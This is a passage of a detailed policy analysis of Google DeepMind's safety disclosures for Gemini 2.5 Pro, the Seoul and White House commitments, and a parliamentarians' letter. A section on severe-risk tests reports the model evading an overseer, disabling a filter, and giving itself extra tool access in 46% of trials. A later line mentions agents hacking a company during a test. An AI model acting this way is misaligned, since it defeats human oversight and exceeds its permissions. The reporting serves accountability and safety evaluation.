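In other respects the promises became looser. The company dropped its fixed testing intervals and instead intended to test its most powerful models "regularly". Under version 1.0, if a model reached the early warning thresholds before safeguards were ready, the company "would" pause deployment or development, or else add protocols such as more precise tests, whereas under version 2.0 its response "may" include a pause.

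Google DeepMind also said its adoption of the policy might depend partly on whether its rivals did the same, arguing that some safeguards do society little good unless every company with a comparable model uses them. This is true of some measures. Securing one company's model weights, for example, achieves less if a competitor leaves an equally dangerous set unguarded. But the argument is close to the one Hassabis had used to defend publishing the Chinchilla research, and it could be used to excuse almost as much.

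The most important change for Gemini 2.5 Pro was to the rule on launches. Once a model reached a critical capability level for misuse, staff had to write a safety case showing that they had reduced the severe risks to an appropriate level, and people outside the project had to be able to assess it. A corporate governance body then had to find the case adequate before the model reached general availability, which the company defined as public release for production use without significant restrictions on users or uses. An experimental release open to anyone would arguably come before general availability, so the policy in force in March 2025 may have let the public get access to a dangerous model before the governance body had ruled on its safety case.

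The rule may never have applied to an experimental Gemini model, since it covered only models that had reached a critical level. But without published results, outsiders could not know which models, if any, had reached one.

In Version 1.0, the company did not promise such results. It promised to publish "substantive revisions" to the policy itself, and wrote that it was exploring when to alert "relevant stakeholder bodies" that a model had reached a threshold. Version 2.0 has a section on disclosure, but the company's practice did not change quickly after its release, as the record of the Gemini models shows.

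### Safety documents from Gemini 1.0 to Gemini 2.0 Flash

Google began well, launching Gemini 1.0 in December 2023 with a technical report and referring readers to it for details of the adversarial testing. It also tried a new kind of document, a "system card", for the version of its Bard chatbot that ran on Gemini Pro. The card described the model as part of a product, in language meant for journalists, auditors and policymakers who were not engineers. Google wrote at the time that it was "committed to reporting specific capabilities, limitations, risks, and mitigations" for its generative AI systems.

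Google announced its next major model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, in February 2024. It published results from the model's dangerous capability tests four months later, in June.

Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash to the public in December 2024 and made the model generally available in February 2025. That same month, Google said in a blog post, *Responsible AI*, that it had used the Frontier Safety Framework to evaluate Gemini 2.0, but it published no results from the evaluation. In April 2025 Thomas Woodside, co-founder of the Secure AI Project, pointed out that Google had last published a report on dangerous capability tests in June 2024, for a model announced that February (Gülen, 2025, *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin*). He questioned whether the company was committed to publishing its evaluations on time.

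Woodside's point does not show that Google had stopped testing. If the company's account is accurate, it had tested Gemini 2.0 but not reported the findings, which may have been entirely reassuring. But over ten months, a long time in this industry, Google had gone from one generation of models to the next without giving outsiders anything to check.

The model card for Gemini 2.0 Flash was late as well. It describes Google's practice in spring 2025, which suggests it came out several months after the model, a far longer delay than the 22 days for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google could fairly argue that the White House commitments didn't apply, because they cover only models more powerful than the industry frontier and Flash is its smaller and cheaper line. But the delay still means that Google was already used to releasing models before documenting them when it launched Gemini 2.5 Pro, which plainly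 mattered more.

Google's internal rules did not prevent this. In its 2025 progress report, the company listed technical reports and model cards among its governance requirements for models and wrote that it published cards for its "most capable models". It did not commit to having them ready by launch day. A reviewer could therefore approve a launch before the card was finished without obviously breaking the rules.

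### The end of the weapons pledge

In the blog post of 4 February 2025, Hassabis and James Manyika, a Google senior vice-president, also made a larger change by announcing new AI Principles alongside version 2.0 of the Frontier Safety Framework. The new principles dropped the 2018 version's list of applications that Google would not pursue. That list included weapons, other technologies whose main purpose was to injure people, and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms.

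Hassabis and Manyika did not mention weapons in the post. They gave several reasons for revising the principles in general:

- AI had become a general-purpose technology that billions of people used.
- Bodies such as the G7 and the International Organization for Standardization had since published common standards.
- Countries were competing for leadership in AI "within an increasingly complex geopolitical landscape", and democracies ought to lead.
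- Companies and governments that shared democratic values should work together on AI that, among other things, "supports national security".

Only the last two have much to do with weapons. They are reasonable grounds for working with democratic armed forces, and many people who worry about AI would accept them. But they do not explain why Google needed to drop the whole list, including the line on surveillance, when it could have written an exception for defence.

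Google kept a weaker test. It would still weigh whether a project's benefits "substantially outweigh potential risks", and it would stay consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. The 2018 principles included a similar test for technologies that might cause harm, but they banned weapons separately. Without that ban, Google could weigh weapons projects like any others. The company had at least left itself room for this change by warning that the 2018 list "may evolve".

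Hassabis had reportedly made a ban on military use a condition of selling DeepMind in 2014, yet his name was on the announcement. He may have changed his mind for the reasons he gave, or he may have disliked the decision and thought he would keep more influence by supporting it in public. Either way, Google could abandon the pledge without asking anyone, because it had made the promise only to itself. But it had promised governments that it would publish safety reports, and they could at least complain if it didn't.

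## March to June 2025: Gemini 2.5 Pro is released before its safety documents

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro seven weeks after it dropped the weapons pledge, without publishing anything about the model's safety. It took another 12 weeks to publish the full set of safety documents and gave more than one explanation for the delay.

### The first 22 days

Kavukcuoglu (2025), Google DeepMind's chief technology officer, announced Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 in *Gemini 2.5*, a post that called it Google's "most intelligent" model. The post does not use the word "safety", but it lists the model's scores in reasoning, science and coding and reports its immediate first place on LMArena, a leaderboard that ranks models by which answers people prefer.

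The newsletter Transformer noticed the omission that week and called the release "one of the most irresponsible in recent memory". It mainly complained that without a model card, nobody outside Google could tell whether the company had tested the model at all. OpenAI and Anthropic had recently warned that their own models were close to being able to help someone build a biological weapon, and Google was advertising a model that beat theirs. Transformer asked Google DeepMind for comment but had received no reply when it published.

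On the first day, only subscribers, who paid $19.99 a month in the United States, could use the model in the Gemini app. Developers and businesses could also try it in AI Studio, Google's site for building software with its models. Google had not yet set prices there, which is presumably why PauseAI describes the model as free to anyone from the start. Four days later, on Saturday 29 March, Google opened the model to free users of the Gemini app, 18 days before it published the first safety document. According to Li, in *Google is surprisingly rolling out Gemini 2.5 Pro (exp) to free users*, the company wanted to get the model "into more people's hands asap".

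Google explained the missing document twice in the following week. On 2 April a Google DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune that the company had tested the model before releasing it and that a report and model cards were "forthcoming". On 3 April Tulsee Doshi, Gemini's head of product, told TechCrunch that Google had not published a card because it considered the model an "experimental" release, according to PauseAI's *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*. Both statements could be true, but the spokesperson made the documents sound late, while Doshi's explanation implied that none were due yet.

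Fortune also asked whether Google had given the model to UK AISI or its American counterpart for testing. Nolan and Kahn reported on 9 April that the spokesperson did not answer.

Google published the model card on 16 April, 22 days after the release. The next day, a spokesperson told Fortune that it was "inaccurate" to suggest Google had gone back on its commitments.

### How the card changed

In the April card, Google covered the Frontier Safety Framework tests in one bullet point, gave no results, and mentioned no outside testers. It promised a separate report on dangerous capabilities, "coming soon".

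Google published the results within weeks, though apparently as part of the card. By 9 May the card had grown to 17 pages, more than half of them about severe risks, and Google had removed the sentence promising a separate report.

The results were probably public a little earlier than that. PauseAI found that Google had updated the card on 28 April to mention "third party external testers", a phrase that appears in the May version's section on severe risks. Google also marked several results in the May version as corrections of figures it had already published. The first results therefore most likely appeared on 28 April, 34 days after the public got the model. They appeared by 9 May at the latest, after 45 days.

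In April Google wrote in the model card that its evaluations "were held prior to release". In May it wrote only that it had conducted them to improve the model and inform decisions. This small edit may matter because it removed the card's clearest statement about when the tests took place, though it could be routine editing, since the card by then covered a second version of the model.

The figures for everyday safety changed too. In April Google reported that the model broke its content rules on image prompts 4.2 percentage points less often than Gemini 1.5 Pro. In May it put the improvement for the same model at 0.8 points, while the improvement on text prompts rose from 3.6 points to 7.0. Google said that it had switched to better tests and that readers should not compare the two sets of numbers. In June it reported that the final model broke the rules on image prompts slightly more often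 than Gemini 1.5 Pro did, though staff who checked the failures by hand found none of them egregious. Readers could not tell how much of the change in the image results from April to June was due to the model and how much to the tests.

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro generally available on 17 June, 84 days after the first release, and *We're expanding our Gemini 2.5 family of models* (Doshi, 2025) pointed readers to the technical report. That report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), which Google later revised, finally gave some absolute rates. Google used other AI models to attack Gemini 2.5 Pro automatically, and they got it to break the rules on dangerous content 24.3% of the time, compared with 43.5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. These were deliberate attacks, so the rate for ordinary users should be much lower.

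### What the tests for severe risks found

Google tested for four kinds of danger. The table compares its results for the version it released in March with those in the technical report.

| Area | March version, from the May card | Technical report | Critical capability level reached? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Detailed knowledge, but no consistent help through the key steps | Same finding | No |
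| Cyber attacks | 4 of 12 hard challenges solved | 6 of 12 solved | No, but the model passed an alert threshold |
| AI research | Average score of 0.73, where 1 matches a good human solution | Best runs scored 50% to 125% of the best expert solutions | No for full automation, "likely no" for a large speed-up |
| Undermining human control | 2 of 5 stealth tests and 2 of 11 awareness tests passed | Same counts, from the March version | No |

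To test whether the model could help with weapons, staff used multiple-choice questions and had experts judge longer answers. A model that fails the multiple-choice questions probably can't help much with a weapon, but one that passes may still lack other things an attacker needs. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher than its predecessors on all the question sets. The experts found some of its answers precise enough that someone might act on them, but it could not reliably get a person past every difficult stage. Google's staff did not run the longer tests for chemical weapons, leaving that subject to outside testers.

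The cyber result was the most serious. A model reaches the relevant critical level if it can cut the cost of a high-impact attack to a tenth or less. Google judged that the March version had not reached this level but had passed the alert threshold, and that a revision "in the next few months" might reach it. In response, Google planned more frequent tests and sped up its work on safeguards. The model in the technical report solved half of the hard challenges, which Google set at the level of an experienced security professional. Some of the rise may come from the method, because Google counted a challenge as solved if the model succeeded once, and it allowed this model 30 to 50 attempts, compared with 10 to 30 for the other models in the comparison.

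The results on AI research depend even more on how staff added up the attempts. Google used RE-Bench, a set of research problems that take a human expert several hours each, and ran five of the seven because the other two need internet access. The scoring formula is:

(model's score − starting score) ÷ (reference score − starting score)

The starting score is that of a poor solution given to the model as an example, and the reference score is that of a good solution written by a human. A model gets 0 if it doesn't improve on the example and 1 if it matches the human. In the May card, Google gave the March version 0.73 in one place and "roughly 10-30% of human expert performance" in another. It had recalculated the first figure using the method of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and seems to have forgotten to update the second. METR's method counts the best of the model's many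 attempts, which probably explains most of the difference.

For the technical report, Google simulated giving the model 32 hours, as either 43 short runs or 16 longer ones. The model's best runs beat the best human solution on two problems. This did not trigger an alert, because Google had set the threshold above human performance. It reasoned that short, self-contained problems are unusually easy for AI systems and cover only a small part of real research. That reasoning is sensible, but Google described the threshold only as "a specific average score", so an outsider cannot judge whether it is too high.

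Google was also more confident in its summary than in its detailed findings. It had no dedicated test for whether the model could double the pace of AI progress, and inferred from the RE-Bench results that the model "likely" could not. In the summary table, it marked the level as not reached, without the "likely".

The last group of tests checked whether the model could evade human oversight. In one stealth test, the model handles customer support tickets and can clear more of them by breaking company rules, provided that an overseer doesn't catch it. In the awareness tests, it has to work out how its environment constrains it and change those constraints, for example by switching off a filter so that it can write an angry email. The model did moderately well on the stealth tests and poorly on the awareness tests. Its best awareness result was on a task that required it to give itself access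 to extra tools, which it did in 46% of trials. Google ran these tests on the March version, so its conclusion that the final model was safe in this respect relies on the two versions being similar.

These findings were mostly reassuring, which makes it less likely that Google withheld them to hide something. However, an alert about cyber attacks would have been awkward to announce alongside the benchmark scores on launch day.

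### The outside testers

In the technical report, Google describes outside testing in some detail but doesn't name the testers. This omission mattered in the dispute that August. The testers were groups from civil society and business, and Google paid them for their time. They could turn off the safety filters and chose their own methods, but they had no access to the model's inner workings.

Outside testers examined the 6 May preview version for "a number of weeks". By that date, the public had been using Gemini 2.5 Pro for six weeks. Google says the testers did not examine the final version. Their testing could inform later safeguards, but it could not have influenced the decision to release the model in March.

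The testers' results broadly agreed with Google's own. One group found the model about as capable of scheming against its users as other models it had evaluated, and not capable enough to cause a catastrophe by doing so. Others found that the model was good at cyber security tasks and that its answers on chemical and biological weapons were too general to help an attacker. Another group looked at radicalisation and harm to democracy, but Google reported what the group had tested and not what it found.

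### The critics and Google's answers

Kevin Bankston, an AI governance adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, made the most detailed criticism. He called the April card "meager" and saw it as part of "a race to the bottom on AI safety and transparency". According to Kahn and Nolan (2025) in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, he offered two explanations for the missing results. Google might not have finished its safety tests when it released the model, or even by mid-April. Or it might have finished them and adopted a policy of withholding the results until the model was generally available.

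Google answered the first charge by saying that it had tested the model before release. Its spokesperson specified "internal development evaluations and assurance evaluations". Development evaluations monitor a model during and after training. Staff outside the development team run assurance evaluations, which mostly check for bias and breaches of content rules. The spokesperson did not mention the Frontier Safety Framework's tests for severe risks.

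The cards leave it unclear whether Google finished the tests before release. In April Google listed the Framework tests among the evaluations held "prior to release", but it was writing about the preview and may have meant the preview's release. In May Google wrote that, because of its tests of Gemini 2.0, it had not expected Gemini 2.5 to reach any critical level. Google would hardly have needed to rely on tests of an older model if it had already finished testing the new one. This gives Bankston's suspicion some support, though Google may only have been explaining how its safety margin works.

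If Google did release Gemini 2.5 Pro before finishing its tests, it was relying on the safety margin in its alert thresholds. The margin seems to have worked, since the model passed an alert threshold without reaching the critical level. But the public would have been using the model before Google knew it had passed that threshold. Outsiders also could not check Google's reasoning, because it rested on the unpublished tests of Gemini 2.0.

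Bankston's second explanation was only partly right. Google held its technical report until the model was generally available, as it had said it would, but it published the results on dangerous capabilities at least five weeks earlier. Bankston also worried that a full report "once per model family" would leave out versions Google had adapted for particular purposes, such as coding or cyber security, which can behave very differently from the original. Google later published a separate card for at least one variant, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think.

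Peter Wildeford, co-founder of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, said the card contained so little and came so late that nobody could verify whether Google was keeping its public commitments on safety. Gülen also reports that Wildeford and Thomas Woodside criticised the card for not mentioning the Frontier Safety Framework. That is slightly wrong, because the April card mentions it in one bullet point. But the bullet point gives no results, so it doesn't answer Wildeford, who wanted to be able to check claims like Google's assurance that it had tested the model. The May card met much of his objection.

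Woodside, who had complained about the ten-month gap in Google's reports on dangerous capabilities, also noticed that Google had announced a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, without a report. A spokesperson said one was "coming soon". Woodside hoped this meant that Google would start publishing reports more often, including on models it had not yet released to the public. He got results on Gemini 2.5 Pro within about three weeks at most, but the public already had the model by then, so Google had not met his larger request for results before release.

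Other companies also fell short that spring. OpenAI had released its Deep Research tool weeks before publishing the safety document for it, and it declined to publish a report on GPT-4.1 because it was "not a frontier model". Meta's card for Llama 4 was about as thin as Google's. But OpenAI released two stronger models, o3 and o4-mini, on the day Google's card appeared and had published a safety report on them by the next day, which shows that a company could report promptly on a leading model.

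### The "experimental" defence

Doshi's explanation has some merit. A company that releases a model in stages can learn from early users before settling on a final version, and a document written at the first stage soon goes out of date. The 6 May preview, for example, scored 75.6% on a coding test, up from 70.4% for the March version, but did slightly worse on several others.

This argument works best when the early users are few and know what they are getting. Google opened the March model to every user of its app within four days, and by mid-April it was also making the model widely available to American college students. The launch post gives no number of users, but this was not a small trial. Google also gave users little reason for caution. In the post, Kavukcuoglu included "experimental" in the model's name, asked for feedback and said that higher usage limits for commercial work would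 come later. The rest of the post promoted the model as the best Google had ever made. He did not tell users that the safety results were unpublished, or that "experimental" meant Google did not think it owed them a model card.

The label also had little to do with the model itself, since the preview that was ready for a card on 16 April was the same model that had supposedly not needed one on 25 March. In the May card, Google changed the model's name back to "Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental (03-25)". Google may have used the three weeks between the two releases to finish its tests or write them up.

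Basu Mallick and Kilpatrick (2025) wrote in *Gemini 2.5* that the version Google declared stable on 17 June was identical to the 5 June preview. Doshi wrote that companies such as Snap had already been using the latest versions in their own products for weeks. Google had thus tied its fullest safety report to general availability, a stage that changed neither the model nor, for some customers, how they used it. In August, British parliamentarians asked Google to define deployment as the point when a model becomes publicly accessible, according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025).

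Google also showed in May that it could document a model quickly, updating the card within three days of the 6 May preview. The update included new benchmark scores and everyday safety results, but for severe risks staff repeated only some of the cyber tests and otherwise relied on the March results. A short first card with a promise of updates would have dealt with the worry about documents going out of date, and Google adopted that approach once it had published a card.

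### Hassabis's part

No decision by Hassabis about the release or its documents appears in Google's announcements, model cards or technical report, or in Fortune's April reporting. Kavukcuoglu signed the launch post, Doshi signed the announcement of general availability, and unnamed spokespeople responded to Fortune. It is not known whether Hassabis pressed for an earlier model card, approved the delay or left the matter to others.

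His superior's view is much clearer. At Google's developer conference in May, Pichai (2025) said in *Google I/O 2025* that Google used to save its best models for the event but was now "just as likely to ship our most intelligent model on a Tuesday in March". He wanted the best models in users' hands "ASAP" and was proud that the company was "shipping faster than ever". Pichai saw the release that critics called irresponsible as an example of how Google ought to work, and Hassabis would have found it hard to persuade him to postpone it.

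If Hassabis's staff had finished all the tests by 25 March, they could have published a model card that day without delaying the launch. In that case, the failure to publish looks like one his own unit could have prevented. If they had not finished, they could have published full results on time only by holding the model back, which might have meant a dispute with Pichai.

It is also unclear who could have held back the release. Google wrote in its model cards that the Responsibility and Safety Council makes release decisions, but in the technical report it wrote only that the council "informs" them, and did not identify who makes them.

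## August 2025: the parliamentarians' letter and whether a Seoul commitment was broken

On 29 August 2025, ten weeks after Google published its technical report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, 63 members of British legislatures accused Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul commitments. They made the accusation in an open letter, PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025). Much of it is hard to prove from the text Google signed, but the part about outside testers is well supported.

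### The letter and its signatories

PauseAI UK, a campaign group, organised the letter, and its volunteers emailed their members of parliament (MPs) to ask them to sign. TIME, which saw the letter before publication, counted 60 signatories. The campaign's page lists 63: 14 MPs, 22 members of the House of Lords (two of them bishops) and 27 members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The signatories included Lord Browne, a former defence secretary, and Baroness Kidron, a campaigner on digital rights.

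The signatories came from at least ten parties, but only about 2% of the 650 MPs in the House of Commons signed. The letter expressed the signatories' own views and was not a finding by Parliament or the government. PauseAI also had a motive to press the accusation, since it wrote in a background document that holding Google accountable would help the passage of future AI regulation. Its dates are therefore worth checking, though Google did not dispute them in its published replies.

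xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, did worse than Google that summer. It had released its Grok 4 model in July and still had not published a safety report on it. OpenAI had taken 22 days to publish its report on Deep Research, as long as Google took to publish its first model card. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, told TIME that other companies worried him too and that his group had chosen Google because it was close by.

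The letter is personal in tone. The signatories wrote of the day "you released Gemini 2.5 Pro" and reminded Hassabis that he expected AGI might arrive within five years. They took it for granted that he controlled the release, which nobody outside Google has established. They then asked Google DeepMind to do three things:

1. define "deployment" so that a model counts as deployed once the public can use it
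2. publish a specific timeline for releasing safety reports on all future models
3. state, for each release, which government agencies and independent groups are testing the model, and exactly when

Hassabis could probably have granted some of these requests more easily than others. His unit wrote the Frontier Safety Framework, so it could have defined "deployment" there, and naming the testers would not have delayed any product. Committing to a timeline was riskier, because if the staff missed a date, Google would have had to delay a launch or break another promise, and Pichai wanted models out as soon as possible.

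The signatories were unfair to Google in one respect. They wrote that a minimal model card had appeared "a month later", when it took 22 days, and they left out the 17-page version and the technical report. Someone who read only the letter would think that Google had still published almost nothing. PauseAI was more careful in the background document. It acknowledged the later reports but pointed out that Google had not named the outside testers in any of them or said whether governments were involved.

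### Google's reply and the outside testers

A Google DeepMind spokesperson told TIME that the company was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made in Seoul. The spokesperson said that Google's models, including Gemini 2.5, undergo rigorous safety checks "as part of our development process", some by UK AISI and other outside testers. Nolan (2025) reported much the same statement in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’ over delayed Gemini*.

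TIME also learned that Google had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with UK AISI and with outside experts including Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, which answered the question Fortune had asked in April. Apollo Research studies whether AI models scheme against their users, and Dreadnode specialises in AI and cyber security. Those subjects match those of two of the unnamed groups in the technical report, though Google has not confirmed which organisation did which tests.

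UK AISI received the model only after its release on 25 March, according to Google. TIME gives no dates for the other three. The outside testing described in the technical report was done on the 6 May preview version, but Google's model card of 28 April already mentioned outside testers, so some of them may have had an earlier version. There is no public evidence that any of them had the model before the public did.

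This makes the spokesperson's phrase "development process" somewhat ambiguous. Most readers would take it to mean checks before release, but if an experimental model is still in development, as Google's labels imply, it also covers a test that began weeks after the public got the model. The statement may well be accurate, but only on the view of deployment that the signatories were objecting to.

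An older promise fits the complaint about UK AISI better than anything in the Seoul text. At the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the British government welcomed commitments from the companies present to allow "pre-deployment testing of their frontier AI models", according to a statement published by the UK Parliament. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report that, by the following spring, three of the four major developers had not yet given the institute the access they had agreed to. The letter's signatories did not use this promise in their complaint. It was also vague, since the companies had agreed to support testing of the "next iteration" of their models, and Gemini 2.5 Pro came well after that iteration.

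Politicians sometimes made the promises sound stricter than they were. Viscount Colville, who later signed the letter, told the House of Lords in July 2025 that companies at Bletchley had agreed not to release frontier models without a "safety card" explaining who had tested them and how. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) records the exchange. Google would have broken such an agreement, but neither the Seoul text nor the government's account of Bletchley contains that promise.

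### What counts as deployment

The Seoul text does not define deployment, so Google and its critics could each choose a deployment date. How punctual Google looks depends heavily on which date is used.

| If deployment began on | Google's label | What Google had published by the end of that day |
|---|---|---|
| 25 March | Experimental | No safety document |
| 16 April | Preview | A model card without results for severe risks or any mention of outside testers |
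| 17 June | General availability | Results for severe risks, and a technical report that described outside testers without naming them |

The signatories have a much stronger case than Google. They wrote that a frontier model is deployed "in every meaningful sense" once anyone on the internet can use it. TIME points out that Google had offered this model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users within days of the release.

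The Seoul text published by the UK government also says that companies may change their approach to the commitments over time, but must then "provide transparency on this, including their reasons, through public updates". Google could have announced its narrower reading by posting a notice that it did not regard experimental releases as deployment. Instead, the public learned of this view nine days after the release, from an executive's answer to a reporter.

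Steven Croft, the Bishop of Oxford, compared Google to a carmaker that asks drivers to report back when the brakes fail. The comparison is harsh, since Google says it had tested the model, and the results it eventually published were mostly reassuring. But Croft is right that Google was testing the model on the public without telling them what it knew about the risks.

The definition of deployment matters most for paragraph I, which requires an assessment before a company deploys a model. Paragraphs VII and VIII don't use the word "deploy" or give a date, so Google could lose the argument over deployment and still defend itself on those two paragraphs.

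### Paragraph I: assessing risks before deployment

Google promised to assess the risks of its frontier models before deploying them. It says it tested Gemini 2.5 Pro internally before 25 March, and nobody has shown otherwise. However, its model cards don't make clear whether it had finished the tests for severe risks by then.

PauseAI claims only that Google violated the "spirit" of paragraph I. Its reasons are that the first safety report came almost a month after the release and did not mention external testing. Neither reason quite fits, because both concern what Google published, and the paragraph covers only the assessment itself.

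The signatories also overstated the promise. They wrote that Google had committed to tests "with input from" independent evaluators as appropriate. Google had agreed that companies should "consider results" from internal and external evaluations as appropriate. If no outsider has tested a model, there are no outside results to consider, and the company can say it did not think outside tests were appropriate at that stage.

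Google's answer to TIME gives its critics a better argument than PauseAI had when it wrote its background document. Google evidently thought outside testing was appropriate for this model, because it arranged the tests and paid for some of them. But UK AISI, at least, got the model too late to influence the decision to release it. Google could correctly answer that UK AISI isn't part of its home government, the US government, and that tests after release also count because paragraph I covers a model's whole life. But the signatories promised to assess risks throughout that life, "including" before deployment, so later tests can't replace earlier ones.

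Google may therefore have literally broken the commitment, but this is unproven. A breach would be much more likely if Google's records showed that staff finished the severe-risk tests after 25 March, though Google could still claim that it had relied on its tests of Gemini 2.0 to assess the risks. PauseAI's milder charge seems fair, mainly because UK AISI got access late.

### Paragraph VII: public transparency

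Paragraph VII promises "public transparency" about how a company carries out the other commitments. It seems the natural basis for a complaint about late documents, but the critics made little use of it. The signatories quoted the phrase but based their main charge on paragraph VIII, and PauseAI does not list paragraph VII among the violations.

For 22 days, the public had only the word of Google's spokespeople that the company had assessed the model, and the public had no results on severe risks for at least 34 days.

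Google's best defence is that it did publish the safety documents and that nobody had set it a deadline. It could add that its Frontier Safety Framework was public throughout, so outsiders knew how it meant to assess its models even when they lacked the results for this model.

Google could not easily rely on the exceptions for dangerous or commercially sensitive information, because it published the results of the severe-risk tests itself within about six weeks.

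The missing deadline is a harder problem for the critics, but it doesn't leave Google free to publish whenever it likes. Under English law, if the parties to a contract for services have not agreed a date, the supplier must do the work within a reasonable time. The Seoul commitments are not a contract, but the same test seems sensible.

It is debatable how long a delay was reasonable in the spring of 2025. Google updated its card within three days of the May preview, and OpenAI later published its GPT-5 report on the day it released the model. But under a strict same-day rule, staff might rush their tests or publish too little detail. If the limit had been a month, Google's first card would have been on time, but its results for severe risks would have been at least a few days late.

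Doshi did not claim that staff needed more time to write the card, which makes the delay hard to excuse. But a late report is different from a refusal to report, and the wording of the Seoul commitment does not support a firm conclusion that Google broke it.

### Paragraph VIII: explaining who took part

PauseAI's strongest claim is that Google "explicitly" violated paragraph VIII, in which companies promise to explain "how, if at all" outsiders such as governments help assess the risks of their models. According to PauseAI, Google did not say whether governments were involved in the testing, even when reporters asked.

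The dates support most of this. Google confirmed UK AISI's involvement only on 29 August, 157 days after the release and 73 days after general availability. It was therefore late by both its own definition of deployment and the signatories' definition.

Google has a reasonable reply. Paragraph VIII is about how outsiders take part, which does not necessarily mean naming them, and Google had explained in the technical report how its testers worked. It could also argue that the paragraph commits a company to explaining only its general practice.

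But governments are the first example of an outsider in the paragraph, and Google's technical report described the testers as groups from civil society and business. Google has not disclosed how long after 25 March UK AISI received the model. If UK AISI received it before 17 June, the report left out a government body that had the model. If UK AISI received it later, Google could have written that no government had tested the model yet. Google could have disclosed either fact in one sentence. Because Google chose to explain the outside testing of this particular model, its general practice is a weak justification for leaving governments out.

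Google probably breached paragraph VIII between the release and the end of August. "Explicitly" is too strong, because the paragraph has no deadline and does not clearly require an explanation for each model. Google's refusal to answer Fortune shows that the company knew people wanted the information, yet it still left it out of the technical report two months later. The refusal was not itself a breach, because Google had never promised to answer journalists.

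The letter seems to have prompted the disclosure, as Google gave TIME the names for its article on the day the letter came out. This repaired much of the breach, though people who consult a model's safety documents shouldn't also have to find a magazine article. Kidron put the point well in her statement supporting the letter, writing that it was important to "know the identity of those who have tested it".

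### The White House pledge

The signatories did not mention the White House commitments. PauseAI claimed elsewhere that Google appeared to have violated them "at least in spirit".

The wording of the pledge is worse for Google than the Seoul text because it covers "public releases" of significant new models, and the release of 25 March was public even though Google labelled it experimental. The pledge is also more specific about the required contents. The April card fell short of these requirements because it had no results from the tests for dangerous capabilities, while the May card and the technical report met most of them.

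Google's defence is again that the pledge set no deadline, and it is fairly strong here because the company did eventually publish a report of roughly the kind it had promised. The companies had agreed to keep the pledge until regulation replaced it, and no such regulation had arrived. This weakens any argument Google might make that a pledge to the Biden administration meant little after that administration left office in January 2025. The Seoul commitments were more clearly still in effect, since the UK government had added new companies to the list of signatories on 7 February 2025, less than seven weeks before Google released the model.

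PauseAI's claim about the spirit of the pledge is reasonable, since for three weeks Google's users had only the marketing.

### What ministers said

The British government had helped write the Seoul text, so it could have given an authoritative view of what the text required. It avoided doing so both before and after the letter.

In June and July 2025 ministers received three written questions on the subject. Two were about Google's compliance, namely whether the technology secretary would discuss it with the company and what assessment he had made of it. The third, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), was how he would help ensure that all the companies kept their promises. Feryal Clark answered each time that she expected companies to stand by their agreements and that UK AISI was talking to the developers about their safety frameworks. Parallel Parliament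 shows that in the two answers about Google she also welcomed the company's plans to publish safety cases, but she did not address the documents it had published late.

Lord Vallance, the minister who answered Colville in the Lords that month, described UK AISI's work and did not mention Google.

After the letter, the government made another voluntary arrangement with Google DeepMind. This was a non-binding memorandum, in place by the end of December 2025, that included closer work with UK AISI, according to Parallel Parliament. A minister said in February 2026 that the two would exchange more technical information about what frontier models can do and the security risks they pose (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). That may well improve the testing, but it does not oblige Google to tell the public about the testing.

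In January 2026 a parliamentarian asked whether other developers had given UK AISI the same pre-release access that Google DeepMind had given it for Gemini 3. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that Kanishka Narayan, the minister responsible, declined to give "a running commentary" on which models the institute was testing, citing commercial and security sensitivities. His refusal makes paragraph VIII more important, because if the government will not confirm which models it has tested, the public has to rely on the companies to disclose the testing.

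Some of the signatories kept pressing the issue. Iqbal Mohamed, a critic of the industry who signed the letter, opened a Commons debate on AI safety with help from PauseAI and complained that UK AISI relied on companies' "good will", according to Westminster Brief. In May 2026 another MP told Narayan that voluntary commitments were insufficient. In his reply, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions* (2026), he mentioned existing rules on how people use AI and new powers over illegal content from chatbots, neither of which would make a developer publish its safety tests. That September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, raised the same point with him in the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) because OpenAI's agents had hacked another company during a test.

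### What became of the three demands

Hassabis does not appear to have replied to the letter publicly. He came closest in July 2026, when, according to Semafor, he proposed that developers share new models with an American standards body 30 days before launch. UK AISI had not received Gemini 2.5 Pro before its launch.

In its statements to TIME and Fortune, Google neither accepted nor rejected any of the demands, but it later moved towards two of them. In the April 2026 version of the Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind tied its early warning evaluations to a model's first external deployment, except for low-risk releases. This is close to the definition the signatories wanted, but it applies to when the company tests a model, not when it publishes the results.

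Google gave TIME the names of four outside testers but only one rough date. UK AISI reportedly had access to Gemini 3 before its release, which would be a real improvement on Google's handling of Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the signatories had asked for names and exact dates with every release.

Google offered no timeline for future safety reports in either statement. It could still give the signatories most of what they wanted by publishing a full report the day it releases each model.

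## Autumn 2025 to summer 2026: later Gemini documents and the first legal duties

Google had already begun to publish safety results sooner when the parliamentarians wrote to Hassabis. On 1 August 2025, four weeks before their letter, it released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and published the model card the same day, including the results of its tests for severe risks. Over the following year, most of the main Gemini models seem to have come with a card at or near launch. But the later cards were less detailed, and in February 2026 Google again released a much stronger system without any safety results. By then the European Union and California had turned some of the old promises into law.

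### The releases and their documents

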